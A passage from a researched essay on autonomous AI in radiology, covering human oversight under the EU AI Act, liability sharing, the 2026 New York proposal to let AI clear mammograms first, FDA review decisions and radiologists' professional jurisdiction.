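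Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that fits a system's risks and autonomy. It doesn't clearly require a doctor to look at every image, so having someone re-read a sample of the images, with the power to stop the AI, might satisfy it. Other laws may still require a doctor's signature, as the UK's radiation rules do.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on AI makers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. The experiments on radiologists support this, since heat maps may have helped them reject wrong advice more than information about the AI's accuracy did. Warning a radiologist about automation bias won't help much if the hospital gives her too little time to check the AI's output.

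### Responsibility without control

A supervisor in that position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, although she had little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

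The radiologist in Bernstein's experiments doesn't fit this description well. She could examine the scan herself, and in the versions where participants sided against her most often, the AI was right and she was wrong. The closest case is when both missed the bleed, and half of the participants still sided against her. But they judged only the radiologist, so the experiment can't show how they would have divided the blame between her, the hospital and the AI's maker.

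A better example would be a radiologist who has to sign 200 AI-cleared chest X-rays in an hour. She has 18 seconds for each, far less than a proper reading takes. Her signature suggests that a doctor has checked the X-ray, but she hasn't had time to do so properly. Even with enough time, she wouldn't be an independent check, because seeing the AI's all-clear could make her more likely to miss what it missed, as happened in the British mammography experiment.

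There are still good reasons to put one person in charge. A patient needs someone who can explain what happened. Someone must also be able to switch the AI off at once, and if ten people share that job, each may assume that another is watching. Amoei and colleagues address this problem by proposing that named people have the power to pause a tool.

These arguments are compatible if a person's responsibility matches what she can control. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which discusses Romanian practice, similarly describes the usual rule as holding responsible the person who could have anticipated and prevented the harm but didn't. A steward can reasonably answer for the threshold she chose, the checks she skipped or a warning she ignored, but not for every missed case. If a hospital's AI clears 4,000 X-rays a year and misses something significant in one of every 400,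 as in the British silent trial, about ten patients a year will get a wrong all-clear even if she does her job perfectly.

A hospital can test whether its steward has real control by asking whether she has time to do the checks, can see the AI's errors, and can change the threshold or stop the AI without a manager's permission. If she lacks real control, the managers who withheld the time or authority should answer for the result.

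### Shared liability and the hospital's part

Doctors disagree about who should be liable for harm involving AI. In a survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, cited by Parikh and Lexa, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the maker. Patients may see it differently. *Beyond the algorithm* (Cano Abadía and Goisauf, 2026) describes a survey of men having prostate MRI scans, who held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers. The paper's review of the ethics literature finds support for leaving the main professional responsibility with clinicians while holding hospitals and makers to account.

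How the law divides shared liability can affect how much compensation a patient receives. Suppose a court finds that she lost €500,000 and that the hospital was 60% to blame and the maker 40%. If each owes only its own share, she has to pursue both, and she loses €200,000 if the maker is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, she can claim the full amount from either one, and the two then divide the bill between themselves. Under the EU directive, makers, importers and other suppliers that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Whether a hospital or doctor shares that liability depends on national law.

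There is a good case for having the hospital pay the patient first and then recover the share owed by the AI's maker. The hospital chose the AI, decided how radiologists would use it and holds the records. It can also insure against errors more easily than an individual doctor can. A radiologist who doesn't face the whole claim has less reason to follow an AI she thinks is wrong.

Because the hospital pays for every error under this arrangement, it may avoid a useful AI or make radiologists read every scan twice to protect itself. To recover money from the maker, it also needs evidence from each case, including the software version, the threshold and the AI's original output. Those records could help a patient sue the hospital, which gives it a reason not to keep them. Some companies, including the maker of the first autonomous eye-screening system, promise to cover their own software's errors.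 This reduces the hospital's risk, but only for errors that the contract covers.

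## The New York proposal to let AI read scans first

A hospital that lets AI report scans alone takes on legal risk but needs less of its radiologists' time. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a panel in New York that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulations. The remark set off a loud argument about who should decide what radiologists do.

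### What the executives proposed and who objected

Katz wanted AI to read mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the ones it flagged as abnormal. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, he asked the other hospital executives on the panel whether there was any reason not to push for state rules that would let AI read images "without a radiologist". He expected major savings and better access to breast screening. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight finances, agreed and said it would be "a game-changer".

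David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, made the strongest claims about accuracy. He said that the AI his hospitals use misses very few breast cancers and is "actually better than human beings", and that its negative results are wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 among women not considered high-risk. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the "better than human beings" remark to Katz, but Radiology Business, which gives the fullest account of the panel, attributes it to Lubarsky.

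All three executives are doctors, so the dispute is partly within the profession. But none of them spoke as a radiologist, and radiologists were furious. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would "immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was deeply disappointed and would ask him to clarify his remarks.

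By early December 2026, there was no sign that New York had changed its rules or that Katz's hospitals had begun such a service. The nearest thing to his proposal is in Europe, where the Berlin company Vara announced in September that it had European clearance for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each of the rest. A monitoring system tracks the software's performance at each site and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the measurements fall outside set limits.

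The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists still read every mammogram in the large German study behind the clearance, so the study did not test AI clearing mammograms alone. Whether any screening programme uses the AI this way will depend on national guidelines.

### Three wrong results in 10,000

Cancer is rare in screening, so an error rate of 3 in 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a study at a US clinic for poorer patients that used a different AI to rate each woman's risk. Among the women the AI didn't rate high-risk, screening found 2.3 cancers per 1,000. If Westchester's lower-risk women are similar, someone who cleared all of them without looking at the images would be wrong only 23 times in 10,000.

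The AI does much better than that, but its sensitivity depends on how many cancers there were to find. Suppose it clears 9,000 of 10,000 women and misses cancer in 3 of every 10,000 it clears, or 2.7 women. The table uses the US clinic's rate and two that *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives for whole screening populations, Sweden's without AI and Denmark's with it.

| Cancers per 10,000 women | Missed by the AI | Implied sensitivity |
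|---|---|---|
| 23 (US clinic, women not rated high-risk) | 2.7 | 88% |
| 51 (Sweden) | 2.7 | 95% |
| 82 (Denmark) | 2.7 | 97% |

The first row is probably closest to Lubarsky's claim, because he excluded high-risk women. A sensitivity of 88% would be good, but it doesn't show that the AI beats radiologists unless they read the same women's mammograms and did worse.

The Westchester figure also depends on which cancers count as misses. In the Swedish trial, about 18 in 10,000 women whom two radiologists had cleared without AI later had an interval cancer. It seems implausible that Westchester's AI does six times better by the same definition, even with lower-risk women. The figure more likely covers a shorter follow-up, or only the cancers that radiologists found on the same mammograms. The second explanation would make the figure quite believable, since Swedish radiologists found cancer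 in only about 2 in 10,000 women to whom the AI gave its lower scores. But that count would treat radiologists' findings as the truth, so it couldn't show that the AI is better than they are.

### Whether patients would die

Suhail is almost certainly right that some patients would be harmed. If AI cleared 90,000 women a year, the error rate Lubarsky gave would mean 27 wrong all-clears. Any deaths wouldn't be immediate, though, because a missed breast cancer is usually found at a later screening or as a lump, and the delay would be fatal for only some of the 27. A missed pneumothorax on an emergency chest X-ray could kill someone within hours, so Suhail's warning applies better to that kind of image than to the mammograms Katz mainly discussed.

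Radiologists miss cancers too, so the proposal should be judged by whether patients would do worse than they do now. Any AI that only clears scans adds its own misses to the radiologist's. Screening would therefore find somewhat fewer cancers per woman, unless the AI's flags made radiologists search the flagged scans more carefully.

Screening more women could make up for that. If the AI's misses reduced the number of cancers found by 12%, as in the first row of the table, a hospital would need to screen about 13% more women to find as many as before. That might be achievable where a shortage of radiologists limits screening, but not where the limit is too few mammography machines or women being unable to take a morning off work.

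Critics also cited the Stanford experiment in which AI models described images they had never received, as in Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. That experiment tested general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about software built to detect breast cancer. Two gaps in the evidence are better reasons for caution. No trial has tested AI-first reading in a US screening programme, and Moscow, which has gone furthest with autonomous X-ray reports, has published counts of misses but not what happened to the patients.

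### How much money it would save

Suppose again that AI clears 90,000 mammograms a year. If a radiologist reads 50 an hour, as the Swedish team assumed, this saves 1,800 hours, or roughly one radiologist's working year. US radiologists earn $520,000 on average, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, so the hospital would save about $6 per cleared mammogram before paying for the AI. Three-dimensional mammograms take longer to read, but even at half the speed the hospital would save only about $1 million a year.

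Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, made a similar point at a conference in April. According to AuntMinnie, radiologists account for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget, and the system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save at most $92 million, about 8% of that deficit. Brunner is right that this wouldn't rescue the system, though most public hospitals would still want to save that much.

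For a hospital like Scott's, being able to get scans read at all may matter more than the salary bill.

### State and federal rules on who may read

Infobae reports that New York law requires a radiologist to supervise and validate every interpretation of a medical image. The state's Education Law more generally treats diagnosing disease as practising medicine, which only licensed people may do. This doesn't necessarily rule out every autonomous test, because US clinics already use eye-screening software whose results no clinician checks. But someone would have to persuade the state that clearing a mammogram is more like running a blood test than making a diagnosis.

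State legislators don't seem eager to loosen the rules. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes a bill advancing in the state Senate that would let people sue a business if its chatbot gives advice only a licensed professional may give. The bill concerns chatbots, so it probably wouldn't cover software that reads mammograms.

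Applying the proposal to mammography, the example Katz chose, would require a change in federal rules as well as New York's. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, a doctor with specified training and experience must interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that doctor.

Most radiology AI reaches the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The existing products are designed to be used with a person who reads the image. For example, a2z Radiology AI (2026), which Pranav Rajpurkar co-founded, has clearance for software that flags 26 kinds of finding on abdominal CT scans so that urgent cases can be read sooner, but specialists remain responsible for reviewing the full images. The company's report-drafting software is on sale in Europe but has no FDA clearance.

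The maker of software that clears mammograms on its own would have no equivalent radiology product to cite, so it would probably need to use the FDA's separate route for new kinds of device. The makers of the eye-screening software used that route in 2018.

### Why the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review

A week after the New York panel, the FDA rejected a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review. The company Harrison.ai had filed it in October 2025, asking for the exemption to cover some detection, diagnosis and triage software if the maker already had clearance for a similar product. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe or Asia, and blames regulation rather than technology. It proposed replacing the review with monitoring after sale, user training and more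 transparency.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that few AI products had been through prospective clinical trials and that the exemption would let entirely new kinds of software into hospitals without review.

*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, by Carey, summarises the reasons the FDA gave in its letter. One was that success with a first product doesn't show that a maker can test the next one properly. Over several years, every application the FDA cleared for one type of detection software had first been put on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had an authorised product. Most makers have a short record anyway. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026)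 counts 740 companies with AI devices of any kind on the FDA's list, 502 of them with only one.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when the software is wrong. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist often can't tell a cancer from a false alarm without a biopsy. The wrong output may already have led to a misdiagnosis by the time anyone discovers the error.

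The exemption wouldn't have allowed any software to work alone, so the refusal didn't directly block Katz's plan. But the argument about unnoticed errors applies more strongly to his plan, because nobody would look at the mammograms the software cleared. The argument is also a problem for radiologists who say that human review makes AI safe.

The FDA is still open to more ambitious products. In 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't clearance, to report-drafting software from Aidoc and Harrison.ai. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced that Harrison.ai's software received the status in November.

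### Who would pay

Medicare generally pays one fee for taking an image and another for a doctor's interpretation. A hospital that let AI clear a mammogram might save the radiologist's time but lose the second fee. Medicare does pay for some AI analysis in hospital outpatient departments, including assessing lung nodules on CT, according to *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). But that software assists doctors who read the scan. AI-first mammography would need something like the billing code for autonomous eye exams, which aren't widely used even with the code.

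Payment matters less to a health system with a fixed income, like the one in Los Angeles, because it keeps whatever it saves. Private radiology practices paid per scan have the least reason to want AI to take over the reading.

### Hinton's forecast ten years on

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was roughly right about narrow detection tasks, as the chest X-ray experiment suggests, but badly wrong about training. US programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiology was the second-highest-paid medical specialty. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

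Semafor attributes the growth to AI making radiologists more effective and so increasing demand for them. That can happen, but it can't explain much if AI assists with only 1% of their tasks. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* says that roughly half of US radiologists use AI in some way, and both figures could be true if most of those radiologists seldom use it. The simpler explanation is that doctors order ever more scans and most of the work of reading them is still manual. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a study in which the wait for a report on an outpatient scan more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, evidently because demand was outrunning supply.

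One popular figure exaggerates the shortage of radiologists. Harrison.ai writes that the US could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The American College of Radiology reports in *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* that it has only a little over 40,000 members, including cancer specialists and physicists. The 42,000 figure seems to come from a 2020 projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges for several specialties combined, including psychiatry and pathology.

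Past growth is a poor guide to what would happen if AI read scans alone. Radiologists' reading hours equal the number of scans multiplied by the time per scan. At Northwestern, AI drafts cut the time per report by 15.5%, so 18% more X-rays would bring the hours back to where they started. With growth of 3% a year, that would take about six years. If AI cleared 90% of scans outright and the rest took as long as before, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold, which would take about 78 years at the same rate.

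So far radiologists have mostly faced the first kind of AI. The second kind would at first affect only screening mammograms and simple X-rays, which take up a limited part of their time. CT and MRI could keep most radiologists busy for years. But a doctor who starts training in 2026 will qualify in about 2031 and may work until the 2060s, and I don't think anyone can promise that demand for radiologists will last that long.

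### Who controls the work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for control of tasks, which he called jurisdiction. They press their claims before legislators and courts, in public opinion and in the workplace. He divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about what to do and treating it. In his account, a profession is most secure where the reasoning takes judgment, and outsiders can take over more easily where the next step follows routinely from the diagnosis.

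Clearing normal mammograms is among the most routine work a radiologist does. A person has to claim that task for software, and a hospital executive can do so by buying the software. Katz was making this claim in public and asking his colleagues to make it to the state as well.

Radiologists also resist competition from other professions. The New York State Radiological Society's *Testimony Submitted for the Joint Legislative Public Hearing on Health* (2026) opposes a wider role for physician assistants, who treat patients but have less training than doctors. The society also opposes a bill that would let chiropractors order and perform X-rays, according to the American College of Radiology's *States Begin to Introduce Bills for 2026*. Both positions may well protect patients, but they also mean we should expect the society to resist AI-only reading whether or not it is safe.

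Abbott's account also helps explain why eye specialists, who kept the treatment, gave up routine screening more easily. Most diagnostic radiologists treat few patients, so if they lose the reading of scans, they need something else to control. Abbott described how a profession can keep authority over the knowledge while others do much of the work. A steward who sets the threshold and audits the results would have that kind of authority.

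Bibb Allen, a leading radiologist from the American College of Radiology, had already warned that if radiologists did nothing, "there is a chance we could be marginalized by AI", according to HealthExec. He urged them to lead its development. Brunner likewise wants radiologists among the managers who make the decisions.

In practice, radiologists' control over AI is less formal. In a 2022 field study, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina followed radiologists in three departments of a US hospital that had AI tools. The AI often disagreed with the radiologists without giving reasons, which left them less certain. Only one department regularly used the AI's results in its final judgments, and its radiologists had developed ways of questioning those results. The other two kept control by largely ignoring the tool. In *Local radiologists see AI as a second set of eyes* (Stephen,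 2026), radiologists in western New York describe AI in those terms, which implies that they remain in charge.

Patients also seem to want a doctor in charge, since few respondents in the survey mentioned earlier supported autonomous AI. People might answer differently if the alternative were a month's wait, which is closer to the choice Katz and Scott say they face.

### Expertise and self-interest

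Radiologists know more than anyone about how readings go wrong, but they could also lose well-paid work. Katz and Scott have to balance budgets, and the software makers want to sell their products. Since all of them have an interest in the outcome, it makes more sense to check their arguments than to compare their motives.

Radiologists' weakest argument is that AI-only reading would immediately kill people, which the evidence from breast screening doesn't support. Their complaint that few products have been through proper trials is much stronger. Outsiders can check it, and the FDA, which has no stake in radiologists' incomes, has also found problems with how makers test their products.

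Radiologists have also produced some of the best evidence for giving AI more of the work. Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist, led the Swedish trial. Such a trial may be easier to run in a country where radiologists are salaried and the second reading is a chore than in one where many earn a fee for each scan.

The executives could answer the strong objection with a trial that randomly assigns women to the usual single reading or to AI-first reading and counts the interval cancers in each group. The Swedish trial only just met its safety criterion with 106,000 women, so this one would probably need at least as many, and several hospital systems would have to join. If AI-first reading did well and radiologists still opposed it as unsafe, self-interest would be a much more convincing explanation of their opposition than it is now.
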